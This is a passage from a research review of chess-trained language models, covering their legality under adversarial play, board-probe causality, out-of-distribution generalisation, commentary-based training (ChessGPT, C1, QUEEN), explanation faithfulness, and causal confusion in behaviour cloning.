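Part of the difference is the amount of data. The Othello network trained on random games had over a hundred times as many games as the one trained on championship games, so that comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of game from the effect of the number of games. Balogh and Jelasity's model trained on 500,000 high-quality games also did badly. In the taxi experiment, the random-walk model had 91 million sequences, against 2.9 million for the shortest-route model. But size can't fully explain the taxi result, because a model trained on 31 million near-shortest routes did no better on the compression test than the one trained on 2.9 million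 shortest routes.

The two papers also differ in what they measure, since the compression and distinction tests cover everything a model considers plausible, while soundness concerns only its first choice. When Balogh and Jelasity compared each model's full set of plausible moves with the legal moves, the models trained on random games matched the rules more closely than those trained on human games, as Vafa and colleagues would predict. A model trained on human games leaves out many legal moves because people don't play them, but its first choice can still be reliable.

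Sensible play also shortens the game. Against random moves, the Lichess next-token model's games lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with about 107 for the model trained on 10 million random games, probably because a model that plays reasonable chess soon checkmates a random opponent. Longer games give a model more chances to fail. The Lichess model failed about a sixth as often per game and about a third as often per reply, so shorter games explain much of its advantage but not all of it. When White instead played the moves to which the Lichess model gave the highest probability, games lasted longer and the failure rate rose from 10.7% to 28.7%, mostly because the model declared the game over too early.

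Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model played well only in positions similar to those in its training games. To test this, they started games with random legal moves instead of an opening from a training game.

| Start of the game | Failed against random moves | Failed against the original adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ten moves from a training game | 10.7% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
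| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The model's good moves no longer return it to familiar positions as easily, and its failure rate climbs steadily, which supports their suspicion. But the decline is gradual. A network that had only memorised patterns from human games would probably collapse after 60 random moves, yet this one got through half of its games against a random opponent.

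### Whether the probed board does anything

Karvonen and others had changed a network's internal representation of the board and seen its moves change to match. But Balogh and Jelasity concluded from several pieces of evidence that, in most of their models, the board representation a probe reads has no causal role in predicting the next move.

One of their adversaries chose the legal moves that made the probe's reading of the board least accurate. This worked, but the adversary was weak at provoking illegal moves. Against the Lichess next-token model, it won only about 6% of games, fewer than an opponent playing at random. When the model made an illegal move, that move would have been legal on the probe's mistaken board only 19% of the time. If the model had been relying on that board, most of its illegal moves should have been legal there.

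Training the probe and the network together was equally unhelpful. It raised the probe's accuracy on the Lichess model from 97.0% of squares to essentially 100%, but the model became barely more sound. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which changes to the last layer's activations would improve the probe's answer and which would improve the predicted move. The two directions of change were almost perpendicular, which suggests that the probe and the move prediction rely on separate parts of the activations.

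The results most likely conflict because the studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, after which only a final step remains to turn activations into token probabilities. Both Karvonen and Li et al. intervened in earlier layers, where the rest of the network could still use the altered board. A network might work out the position in its middle layers, use it to pick a move, and still carry some board information to the last layer. A probe there would read that information, but disturbing it would have little effect because the move would already be settled. This explanation is compatible with all of Balogh and Jelasity's results.

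Other work also suggests that the choice of layer matters. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports that the early layers of a strong chess transformer encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. Like the contents of squares, these strategic concepts were easier to find before the final layers.

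The probes also differed. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as white or black, whereas Karvonen used "mine" or "yours". Balogh and Jelasity's probe was 97.0% accurate, so it got about two squares wrong per position on average, far more than Karvonen's best probes did. It may have recovered the model's representation of the board poorly.

Training data can't explain the disagreement over Lichess-trained networks, since both sides used the same 16 million games, though they wrote the moves differently. Training data may matter more for the other models. A network trained on 500,000 games might not learn an internal representation of the board accurate enough to be worth using.

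None of these objections undermines the joint training result, which shows that a network can make illegal moves even when the board can be read perfectly from its activations. But Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit the activations at every layer, which they would have had to do to show that none of the network's board representations affects its moves.

### Familiar rules on unfamiliar boards

A model that receives only moves must work out the position and determine which moves are legal in it. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested the second task separately in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. Following the method of Ruoss and colleagues, they trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's preferred moves. The network received each position as a FEN string, so it did not have to reconstruct the board from a move list.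 Its output was not restricted to legal moves.

The researchers removed about 2.5 million of the roughly 528 million training positions. A game can reach the removed positions only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. The researchers then tested the network on these and on stranger positions, including some from Chess960, a chess variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The most extreme test gave White up to 15 knights and four rooks, which no legal game can produce.

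| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
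| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network usually makes legal moves even in positions unlike those it was trained on. No training position had more than two white knights, but with up to 15 on the board it still made a legal move nine times out of ten. In the unusual puzzles, 342 positions contained a pinned piece, one that has to stay where it is to shield the king. The network made only four illegal moves in those puzzles, all involving a pinned piece.

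Move quality carries over less well, although the columns for Stockfish's choices exaggerate the difference. A starting position has several good moves, so two strong players will often choose differently, whereas a puzzle normally has only one solution. In complete games, which give a clearer comparison, the network finished between Stockfish's skill levels 2 and 3 in an ordinary chess tournament, and between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black must capture all of them, it finished below the weakest level of a version of Stockfish adapted to the variant, though it still made legal moves 96% of the time.

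*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, a 2026 version of this research, also finds that the network follows rules more reliably than it plays strategically. It adds that the network learns the basic rules of movement first and only later gets better at choosing moves.

Models also play worse when the rules change but the position stays the same. In atomic chess, a capture also destroys the capturing piece and most pieces next to the captured one. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* tested two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on positions where ordinary chess habits are misleading. Their moves reduced their winning chances by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under standard rules. In some cases, a model correctly worked out why a move would fail under atomic rules and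 then played it anyway.

These results weaken the idea that a cloned policy just repeats moves from similar positions in its training data. But they can't show that a model trained on game records would do as well, because the FEN string supplied the board position, which such a model has to reconstruct from the moves. The high failure rates that Balogh and Jelasity found may come mainly from errors in that reconstruction, since a network that is given the board rarely breaks the rules.

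### Tracking the position exactly

Walker and Lyons gave their models the moves of a game and had them report the full state after every move, which means everything in a FEN line along with two move counters. An answer counted only if all 75 labels in the state were right. Walker and Lyons trained the models directly on correct labels from 10 million Lichess games, so the models learned to track a game, not to choose moves.

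Walker and Lyons tested the models on unseen human games and on random legal ones. Random games average about 328 moves, compared with 69 for human games, counting each player's moves separately. Walker and Lyons therefore also cut random games down to the lengths of the human ones. The table gives the share of positions that their transformers reported exactly.

| Transformer size | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
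|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million parameters | 26.7% | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| 8 million | 74.4% | 39.1% | 8.6% |
| 18 million | 99.86% | 92.5% | 59.5% |
| 37 million | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |

The two larger transformers perform almost identically on human games, but the smaller of the two makes nearly three times as many errors on random games of the same length. The largest transformer was exact 99.95% of the time on move sequences that never appeared in training, so memorised openings don't explain the results on human games. Every move in the random games also occurred somewhere in the human games, but the models had trouble applying those moves to boards that people rarely reach.

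Transformers may not be the best design for tracking positions. They compute each answer from the whole list of moves, while recurrent networks update a running summary after each move. The best recurrent network, Mamba-3, got 99.0% of positions exactly right in the shortened random games and 81.1% in the full-length ones.

Some failures on full-length games have little to do with where the pieces are. The largest transformer got all 64 squares right 81.3% of the time, but it often miscounted moves. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) proposes a more lenient standard, which compares the legal continuations of the reported position with those of the real one. A wrong move counter would usually not lower the score, and a misplaced piece would lower it according to how much it changed the legal continuations.

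Karvonen's best probes misread about one square in every four positions. In the human-game results, a transformer of similar size trained with explicit labels reported the complete state correctly in 99.96% of positions. A transformer can therefore learn to represent the board far more accurately than Karvonen's probes found. Next-token prediction may provide too weak a signal to produce that accuracy, since a small mistake about a distant rook often doesn't affect the next move.

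### What a failure counts against

A sceptic can make a good case from these tests. The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a network that had learned them in general form should apply them as reliably after 60 random moves as after ten ordinary ones. The errors are also unevenly distributed, and an adversary can steer a game towards them, which means that they come from gaps in what the network has learned. Even the model trained on 16 million Lichess games failed in about one game in nine against an opponent that moved at random and wasn't trying to cause errors.

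People don't meet this standard either. A model trained on move lists is like a blindfold player who has to remember every move, and blindfold players also lose track of pieces. Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Balogh and Jelasity tested people on the same task, so we don't know how a strong player would do after hearing 60 random moves. Mészáros and colleagues have some evidence on strategy. Their network did much worse against Stockfish in Chess960 than in standard chess, but its Lichess rating, earned against humans and other programs, was about the same in both, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. The two ratings come from separate pools, and the researchers couldn't control who played. Still, Mészáros and colleagues plausibly suggest that human opponents also depend on familiar patterns and lose them when the pieces are shuffled, while Stockfish searches the same way from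 any starting position.

Soundness is also separate from how usable a policy is. A program that picks random legal moves is perfectly sound but plays terribly. The Lichess next-token model isn't sound, but it failed in only about 0.4% of its replies against random moves, compared with 0.15% in ordinary games. The higher rate is still good enough for many purposes, and the opponent that could drive it much higher needs access to the model's probabilities for every possible reply.

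A simple program could block illegal moves, as some researchers already do when they measure playing strength. This would prevent the forfeits but not correct the network's internal representation of the board. If that representation has a bishop on the wrong square, the error will also affect which legal moves the network chooses.

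## Training on moves together with commentary

Most game records don't explain the moves. Chess books, annotated games and forum posts often do, and a language model can train on them just as it trains on moves. Feng and colleagues built ChessGPT on the idea that people learn both from playing and from explanations in words, and that a capable program should do the same. If a model learns from commentary why players choose their moves, that might help it choose moves for their consequences and not just because they are common.

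### What ChessGPT learned from

Feng and colleagues collected about 43 gigabytes of text.

| Kind of text | Main contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 17.5 million Lichess games, 440,000 games by professionals, 3 million games between chess engines, 3.2 million puzzles, 1.9 million computer-generated exercises on notation and rules | 26.3 GB |
| Writing about chess | web pages, 73,000 blog articles, about 8,000 books, 140,000 forum posts | 14.0 GB |
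| Moves with comments | 245,000 annotated games, transcripts of 83,000 videos | 1.6 GB |
| Conversations | 410,000 Reddit discussions, 4,000 answers written by GPT-4 | 0.9 GB |

ChessGPT-Base is RedPajama-3B, a general-purpose language model with 2.8 billion parameters, after one pass of training on all the data except the conversations. ChessGPT-Chat is ChessGPT-Base after further training on conversations, some about chess and some not.

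Annotated games connect words to moves most directly, but they make up less than 2% of the training text. What a model can learn from them is also limited because an annotator's comment normally comes after the move it explains, so a model that predicts text from left to right predicts the move before it reaches the reason. The comment can still help with later moves in the same game, and learning to predict comments may improve weights that the network also uses for moves.

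Feng and colleagues trained a second model, ChessCLIP, only on annotated games. It has two networks, one for text and one for a position and the last move, which are trained to produce similar outputs when a comment belongs to a move. To choose a move, ChessCLIP compares every legal move with a written description and picks the closest match.

### How ChessGPT did on its tests

The first group of tests measures how well a model tracks the board. In one, the model reads a list of moves followed by the square of one piece, and must name a square that piece can legally move to. ChessGPT-Base was right about 98% to 99.5% of the time in real games and 93% to 95% in synthetic ones. LLaMA-7B, a larger model without the chess training, was right 30% to 53% of the time.

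In another test, the model had to convert a list of moves into a FEN line. ChessGPT-Base's answers were 86% to 97% similar to the correct ones, depending on the notation and the length of the game. Similarity is based on how many characters would have to change to correct the answer, so a 60-character line that is 95% similar can have about three wrong characters, which is enough to misplace a piece.

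These results don't show that predicting players' moves taught ChessGPT to track the board. Its training data also contained 1.9 million exercises, which included converting move lists to FEN, one of the two tested tasks, and listing the legal moves after a game, which is very close to the other.

In the second group of tests, the model judges positions and comments, and in the third it chooses moves. Feng and colleagues found that a small addition to the prompt could change the results a great deal in both groups. They added the curly brace that opens a comment to the prompts for the judgement tests, and for positions with a checkmate in one move, a comment saying that the checkmate was there.

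| Test | Base, plain prompt | Base, with addition | Chat, plain prompt | Chat, with addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which side is ahead, if either (three options) | 43.1% | 53.7% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| Which comment belongs to the last move (four options) | 33.2% | 38.8% | 35.7% | 34.7% |
| Find checkmate in one | 26.5% | 71.4% | 59.4% | 56.8% |

The most striking result is that ChessGPT-Base wrote the checkmating move 71.4% of the time with the hint and 26.5% without it. It had often learned enough to find the mate but failed to do so without the hint. The hint may help by revealing that a checkmate exists, which leaves few moves to consider. It may also make the text resemble an annotated game or a puzzle, where the next move is nearly always the solution, rather than an ordinary game, where players sometimes miss a mate. ChessGPT's puzzle data state the theme, such as "mateIn2", before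 the solution, so the model was trained on many examples of a mate following its announcement. A live game comes with no such hint, so the lower figure is the better guide to how ChessGPT-Base would play.

ChessGPT-Chat did about as well without the hint as with it. Training on conversations seems to have given it much of the benefit that the base model got from the hint. Its score also depended on the scoring method. With the hint, it scored 56.8% when it wrote a move and 11.3% when it had to rank a list of moves.

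The remaining test covers general play. Feng and colleagues had Stockfish rank all legal moves in a position, gave the best move a score of 100% and the worst 0%, and varied the players' ratings in the header. Moves chosen at random would average about 50%. ChessGPT-Base, playing White, scored as follows:

| Rating stated in the prompt | Move score |
|---|---|
| 700–1000 | 59.4% |
| 1200–1500 | 58.9% |
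| 1700–2000 | 59.6% |
| 2700–3000 | 59.8% |

The differences are smaller than the margin of error. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned an average policy and made little use of the ratings. They also found that its attention to the rating tags was weak when it chose a move. Karvonen showed with a skill vector in a much smaller network that a language model can represent skill, so the flat scores may reflect this model's training or this prompt. The prompt that Feng and colleagues print ends with an English instruction to choose a move based on the ratings. Ordinary game records contain no such sentence, which may also help explain why the scores are so close to random play.

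As Black, ChessGPT-Base scored between 51.9% and 53.0%, no better than LLaMA, but these figures may be meaningless. In the one Black position the paper prints, capturing the pawn that attacks Black's queen scores 0, while a knight move that lets White take the queen scores 1. If the whole test used this scale, a higher score means worse play.

### The same request in different words

Feng and colleagues also questioned the models in ordinary conversation, and ChessGPT-Base did much worse. When they gave it a list of moves followed by "Convert the PGN to FEN", all three of its answers repeated the game and then continued it. When they asked for a step-by-step analysis of the same game, one answer briefly remarked on the opening, another recommended chess software, and the third copied the moves and added one more.

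ChessGPT-Chat usually did what it was asked. All three of its conversions put every piece on the right square and got only the move counters wrong. Its move-by-move analysis of the opening was mostly reasonable. Its additional training included far less chess than the base model's training, so it can't have learned to track the board there. The base model must already have had that ability, and the conversations must have taught ChessGPT-Chat to use it to answer questions.

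ChessGPT-Base learned to imitate text in which a game record usually continues with another move, and an unfamiliar request in English doesn't change that. High scores on a task in one format therefore show that the network can do the task when the text leads up to it in the right way, but not that a user, or the network itself while choosing a move, can use that ability whenever it would be useful.

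### Did the commentary improve its play?

A direct way to test whether commentary improves play is to train two copies of the same model, one on games alone and one on games plus commentary, and compare their moves. The ChessGPT paper doesn't report this experiment in its main results or appendices. Feng and colleagues compare ChessGPT with general models trained without its chess data, so any improvement could come from the games, puzzles or exercises rather than the commentary.

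There is some indirect evidence, and it isn't encouraging. ChessGPT-Base matched a comment to the right move only 38.8% of the time even with the helpful brace, when guessing would give 25%. If it had learned to connect annotators' words with positions, it should have done better. ChessCLIP got 63.6% on the same test, so the comments do contain information about the positions. But ChessCLIP found only 2.9% of the checkmates, so a model can be fairly good at matching comments to moves and still be very bad at choosing moves. Feng and colleagues attribute the low checkmate score to a shortage of comments about checkmate in one.

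### A much smaller model that learned no words

*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) presents a direct challenge. KinGPT, the model trained for that paper, has 25 million parameters, less than 1% of ChessGPT's size. Its training data consist only of positions in FEN, each with the best move.

Tang tested the models on 300 Lichess puzzles, 100 each with checkmate in one, two and three moves. Solving a puzzle requires finding every move of the mate, so the puzzles contain 600 positions in total. Half of these are mates in one, because every puzzle ends with one.

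| Model | Training data | Right moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, combined version | 13.4 million positions from puzzles and engine games | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| KinGPT, puzzle version | 13.3 million puzzle positions | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, game version | 54,681 positions from engine games | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | games, puzzles and text | 27.9% | 83.7% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | the same, plus conversations | 21.3% | 76.3% |

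Announcing the checkmate in the prompt also made little difference. ChessGPT-Base's score rose from 27.9% to 30.5%, which is within the margin of error. Tang concludes that the impressive scores of chess-trained language models come largely from pattern-matching, and that the models' abilities are brittle and depend on the benchmark.

The comparison shows that high puzzle scores require neither commentary nor a large general-purpose model. The rest of the conclusion is less well supported. KinGPT's training puzzles came from the same database as the test puzzles. Tang removed exact duplicates of the test positions, but the remaining training puzzles still share the test puzzles' themes, typical arrangements of pieces and guarantee that a strong move exists. KinGPT also trained on its puzzles hundreds of times, while ChessGPT trained on its own 3.2 million puzzles once, among much other data,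 so KinGPT ought to score higher.

The version of KinGPT trained on engine games failed on puzzles, but this is very weak evidence about whether game data in general can teach puzzle skill. The model had fewer than 55,000 positions, about 1/240 as many as the puzzle version, and went through them thousands of times. Only 28.3% of its moves were legal, so it had not learned the rules.

Tang's hint result isn't a replication either. Feng and colleagues gave ChessGPT the moves of a game and put the hint at the end, as an annotator's comment. Tang gave it a FEN line and put the hint at the beginning of the prompt, and two-thirds of Tang's puzzles were longer than one move. The original effect may be real but depend on the format. That would support the criticism that ChessGPT is brittle, but the 71.4% would still measure what it can do with the right prompt.

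A small model's success also can't show how a larger one works. KinGPT and ChessGPT could solve the same puzzle in different ways, and Tang didn't examine the internal workings of either. It is unclear whether "pattern-matching" describes even KinGPT well, since it chose a legal move 99.5% of the time in positions it had never seen.

Another of Tang's experiments tested whether models could use verbal corrections. In one condition, the models got ten attempts at each position. In another, they got up to ten, and after each failure a program explained in words what was wrong with the move and listed the legal alternatives. ChessGPT-Base found the right move in 58.7% of positions with plain repeated attempts but only 33.8% with the explanations. It evidently gave the right move a fair amount of probability in many positions, and the explanations made it less likely to find that move. A model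 that had learned to connect language with play should have been able to use the corrections.

RedPajama, the general model that ChessGPT was made from, improved from 2.0% to 21.2% with the explanations. That is still lower than random guessing would score, since ten different guesses from a list of thirty legal moves would include the right one a third of the time.

### Putting the reasons before the move

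Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, reversed the order of comment and move. (The lead author is Zhenwei Tang; Ethan Tang trained KinGPT.) Their model, C1, has 4 billion parameters and writes a short analysis before it gives its move, so the words can affect the choice. They made it as follows:

1. Stockfish finds the solution to a puzzle, including the opponent's best replies.
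2. A general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, receives that solution and writes four to ten sentences of analysis, pretending to discover the answer.
3. The smaller model trains on about 39,000 of these analyses.
4. It then practises on about 40,000 new puzzles and gets a reward only when its final move matches Stockfish's.

The starting model solved almost none of the 900 test puzzles. It solved 40.9% after step 3 and 48.1% after step 4, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The trained model can outperform Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote its training text, because the answers in that text came from Stockfish.

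Tang and colleagues tested the effect of the commentary by training on 8,000 examples in each run. The standard recipe gave 20.1%. The result fell to 16.3% when Gemini explained the solution openly, without pretending to discover it, and to 17.3% when Gemini didn't know the puzzle's theme. The solutions came from Stockfish in every case, so the wording seems to affect how well the student plays. But the differences are only about twice the sampling error, and no experiment in the paper's main text trains the student on the solutions without any words, so we don't know whether that version would do better or worse than the others.

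KinGPT's results suggest that it could do well with enough data. On 20 puzzle themes it found the right first move 70.3% of the time, against C1's reported 53.6%. The models were tested on different samples of puzzles from the same themes, and KinGPT had trained on more than 150 times as many puzzles as C1. C1 also received a list of pieces and legal moves along with the FEN line. We can't tell from this comparison whether C1 learned more from each puzzle because of the explanations, its earlier general training, or this extra input.

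Practice with rewards raised C1's score on beginners' puzzles from 51% to 65%, but its score on the hardest puzzles fell from 26% to 22%. The fall could be due to chance, since there were only 100 puzzles at each level. Tang and colleagues suspect that on hard puzzles the analysis may not faithfully capture the logic of the solution, which would leave the rewards with little to build on. The reward depends only on the final move, so if C1 writes a false analysis and then gives the right answer, training encourages both.

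### A language model that reads a chess network

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN by connecting a language model with 3 billion parameters to a Leela chess network, which supplies the chess knowledge and already plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. The added connections let the language model draw on Leela's activations, layer by layer, as it writes each word, so it never has to work out the position from a list of moves.

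Bhaskar and colleagues had two reasons for not relying on move records. Records of expert play normally pair positions with moves but don't include explanations, so a language model would have to learn the concepts behind the moves by itself. Earlier attempts to fine-tune language models on chess had also produced only modest players. Jenner and colleagues had found that Leela's activations contain information about future moves, so Bhaskar and colleagues set out to train the language model to interpret those activations.

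Training began with questions that a program could answer. The simplest were about what stood on a square. Later ones were about which checks were available, or which pieces would attack a square after a given series of up to eight moves. At this stage, the researchers left both original networks unchanged and trained only the connections and some new tokens for squares and pieces. The combined model correctly answered 99.97% of questions about the current arrangement of pieces and 96.07% of the hardest questions, which covered attacks and legal moves in future positions.

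It then learned the form of an explanation from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. At this point its estimated rating was 1782. Seven rounds of the following procedure raised it further:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish's choice replaces the worst.
2. The model explains each of the three positions that result. If one of these explanations goes wrong, the procedure moves on to that position and starts again.
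3. Another language model combines the three explanations into a new one for the original position, which says why one move is best and what is wrong with the others.
4. The researchers discard the new explanation if its main line is worse than the old one, according to Stockfish.
5. The model trains on the explanations that remain, usually about 250,000 of them.

Each round teaches the model to give immediately the answer it previously reached by looking a move further ahead. Its ratings over the seven rounds were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. Each is an estimate from only 32 games, so the fall in the fifth round may be noise. The final rating is close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in Lichess blitz and well above those of the general-purpose models in the same comparison. C1 had learned only from puzzles. Its skill at them didn't give it a policy that could play a whole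 game, and it lost all 32 of its games.

Experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that QUEEN's strength depended on Leela's knowledge and on learning to read it, rather than on the explanations. They trained a version without Leela, which received a written list of the pieces and went through the same questions and explanations. After the first 8,400 examples, the full model's first move avoided a serious mistake in 73.9% of tactical puzzles, compared with 9.7% for the version without Leela and 1.3% for a version with Leela but without the preliminary questions. The experiments don't rule out that game records could have supplied the knowledge, because the version without Leela had practised choosing moves in only a few thousand positions and never trained on a large collection of games.

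A further experiment replaced GPT's explanations with text that a program assembled from templates, using an engine's search and a traditional list of positional features. The model trained on this text was stronger than the original after each of the first four stages, with a rating of 2497 after the fourth compared with 2346. This may be because its examples contained better moves, but natural, well-written commentary was clearly not necessary for learning to play well.

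Bhaskar and colleagues considered whether QUEEN just copies Leela's preferred move and then adds an explanation. They took 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves and found that QUEEN differed from Leela in 53.8% of them. They take this as a sign that QUEEN makes its own choices, but the evidence is weak, because an imperfect copy would also differ often when several moves are almost equally good. QUEEN remains weaker than Leela, so some of its improvement over the seven rounds may have come from reading Leela more accurately rather than from better analysis of its own.

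### Testing whether an explanation matches the move

A model can explain a good move fluently even if the explanation played no part in choosing it. In QUEEN's own results on ordinary positions from human games, its first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but the whole supporting line was free of mistakes only 66.6% of the time. In roughly three positions out of ten, it recommended a sound move and justified it with a faulty line. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations out of five, giving QUEEN 4.45 for fluency and 2.76 for its use of chess concepts. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that false claims about concepts such as forks and pins can survive the step that combines explanations, because the filter checks only the moves.

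These measures test whether an explanation is correct. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested whether it contains the model's reason for choosing its move, right or wrong. Parfenova hid every direct mention of the move, then gave the rest of the explanation and the position to a second model, which had to guess the move. The move should be easier to guess if the explanation gives the model's actual reason for choosing it.

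Controls are essential because the second model might guess the move from the position alone. Parfenova used explanations that GPT-4.1 mini, a small general-purpose model, wrote in three styles for each of 50 endgame puzzles. The table shows how often two other models guessed GPT-4.1 mini's move on the first try.

| What the guessing model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
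| Position and explanation, move hidden | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and explanation, move visible | 68.0% | 73.7% |

When the move was hidden, adding the explanations to the position improved the guesses so little that the gain could be chance. Nearly all the useful information was in the move's name. Part of the problem is that the guessing models often failed to name any move. This lowers every figure in the table, though it affects the last row much less than the others.

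On the full set of 200 puzzles, GPT-4.1 mini recovered its own hidden moves from its own explanations 38% to 40% of the time. Parfenova reports the position-only control only for the other two models, so this much higher rate may mean that GPT-4.1 mini chose the same move again from the position alone. It recovered the correct solution from those explanations less than 10% of the time, unsurprisingly, since it had rarely found the solution itself.

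The explanations did affect how other models ranked moves. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B assign a probability to every legal move. Given only the position and a short prompt, it put the correct move among its top three in 42% of puzzles. Adding a brief explanation from a different puzzle lowered this to 26%. With an explanation from the right puzzle, but with the move hidden, the figure was 36%, which isn't reliably different from the result with no explanation.

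Familiar vocabulary is also a poor guide to whether a move is correct. In rook endings, GPT-4.1 mini's move could be recovered from 52% of explanations that used the expected terms, compared with 40% of those that didn't. But the move was correct in 9.2% of cases with the terms and 14.3% of cases without them.

Parfenova points out most of the method's limits. Hiding the move can also remove part of a genuine reason, since it is hard to explain a promotion without mentioning the pawn or where it is going. A reader may fail to guess the move because the reader is weak at chess. The study covers a model that made a legal move only about half the time, so the results may not carry over to C1 or QUEEN.

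Guessing a move from an explanation can't establish that the explanation caused the move. To test that, a researcher would have to change the words and see what the same model does next. C1 would suit this test because it writes its analysis before its move. A researcher could stop it just before the final answer, replace a true statement that the solution depends on with a false one, and let it continue. If the move usually stayed the same, the analysis would have little influence on it. If the move changed to fit the false statement, and equally large changes to unimportant sentences had no such effect, the analysis would partly determine the move.

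## Comparison with behaviour cloning from robots and video games

Robots and video-game agents trained by imitation have the same basic objective as chess language models, but the records they learn from are usually much poorer. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) names chess as one of the few settings where large collections of play already include the players' actions. A video of someone playing Minecraft shows the screen but not which keys the player pressed.

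| | Chess as text | Video games | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model observes | the moves so far | recent images of the screen | camera images, joint positions, speeds |
| What counts as an action | one move, usually from about thirty legal ones | key and button presses, mouse or joystick movements | speeds or joint movements on a continuous scale |
| Does the record fix the state? | yes, if one replays the moves | no, much of the game is off screen | no, things like friction and hidden objects go unrecorded |
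| How fast decisions come | one every few seconds or minutes | about 20 a second | often tens a second |
| Where the actions come from | the record itself | recorded inputs, or guesses from video | recordings of a person or program in control |
| How researchers judge success | results, legal moves, an engine's verdict | tasks completed, human judges | tasks completed, crashes |

Replaying the moves of a chess game always gives the same position, but replaying a player's inputs in a video game may not give the same result. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) recorded people's inputs for five minutes in parts of games without random enemy behaviour, then replayed them from the same starting point. The replay visibly diverged after about one minute in games with continuous actions, and after about three minutes in games with only discrete ones. Even a perfect list of a player's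 inputs is therefore not enough for a model to work out what was on the screen.

Players also act far more often in Minecraft than in chess. At 20 decisions a second, an hour of Minecraft takes 72,000 actions, while a forty-move chess game takes forty from each player. A Minecraft player walking forward in one frame is almost certainly still walking forward in the next, so a network can easily predict actions without learning why people take them.

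### Cues that stop working when the model acts

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets the whole view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same view with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded driving well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking for a while. But when the network itself drives, the light stays off until something else makes the network brake.

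In the notation of causal inference, ordinary training estimates p(a | x), the probability that the expert takes action a when x is observed. A policy acting on its own needs p(a | do(x)), the probability of that action if someone had set x by hand. For example, a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes is correlated with braking, but switching it on by hand would not make an expert brake.

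To test this, de Haan and colleagues drew a small symbol for the previous action on the screen of some Atari games. In Pong, a network that could see the symbol predicted unseen expert moves better than one without it, but scored worse when it played. They also reprint other researchers' results for two networks trained to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V, one of which also received the car's recent path.

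| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on recorded driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Extra information improved the predictions but made the driving worse. This is a reason to be cautious about chess results such as Maia-3's. Seeing earlier positions helped the network predict human moves, but it may not have helped it play better.

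As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset works, either by letting the network act or by asking an expert about selected situations. Both options require information beyond the recordings.

### Copying the last action

The previous action is the most common misleading cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for a policy that can see recent history and repeats the expert's previous action. *MOON* (2026) summarises a related fault in self-driving systems, called inertia. A policy that knows its own speed learns that a stopped car tends to stay stopped, and may never pull away.

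*Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy trained to imitate recordings of an expert's flights. On 5,000 unseen frames of expert flight, the policy's first velocity command had a median error of 0.02 metres per second, and it picked the same type of manoeuvre as the expert 98% of the time. But when it flew 60 missions itself, it completed none of them, crashing in 51.7% and running out of time in the rest.

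The researchers found the reason by swapping one input at a time for the same input from another frame. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed the policy's command by only 0.01 metres per second, while replacing the record of its last command changed it by 0.85. The policy was mostly copying its last command and almost ignoring the camera image and the goal. When they trained a new policy without the last command, it copied the drone's measured velocity instead and crashed in 70% of its missions.

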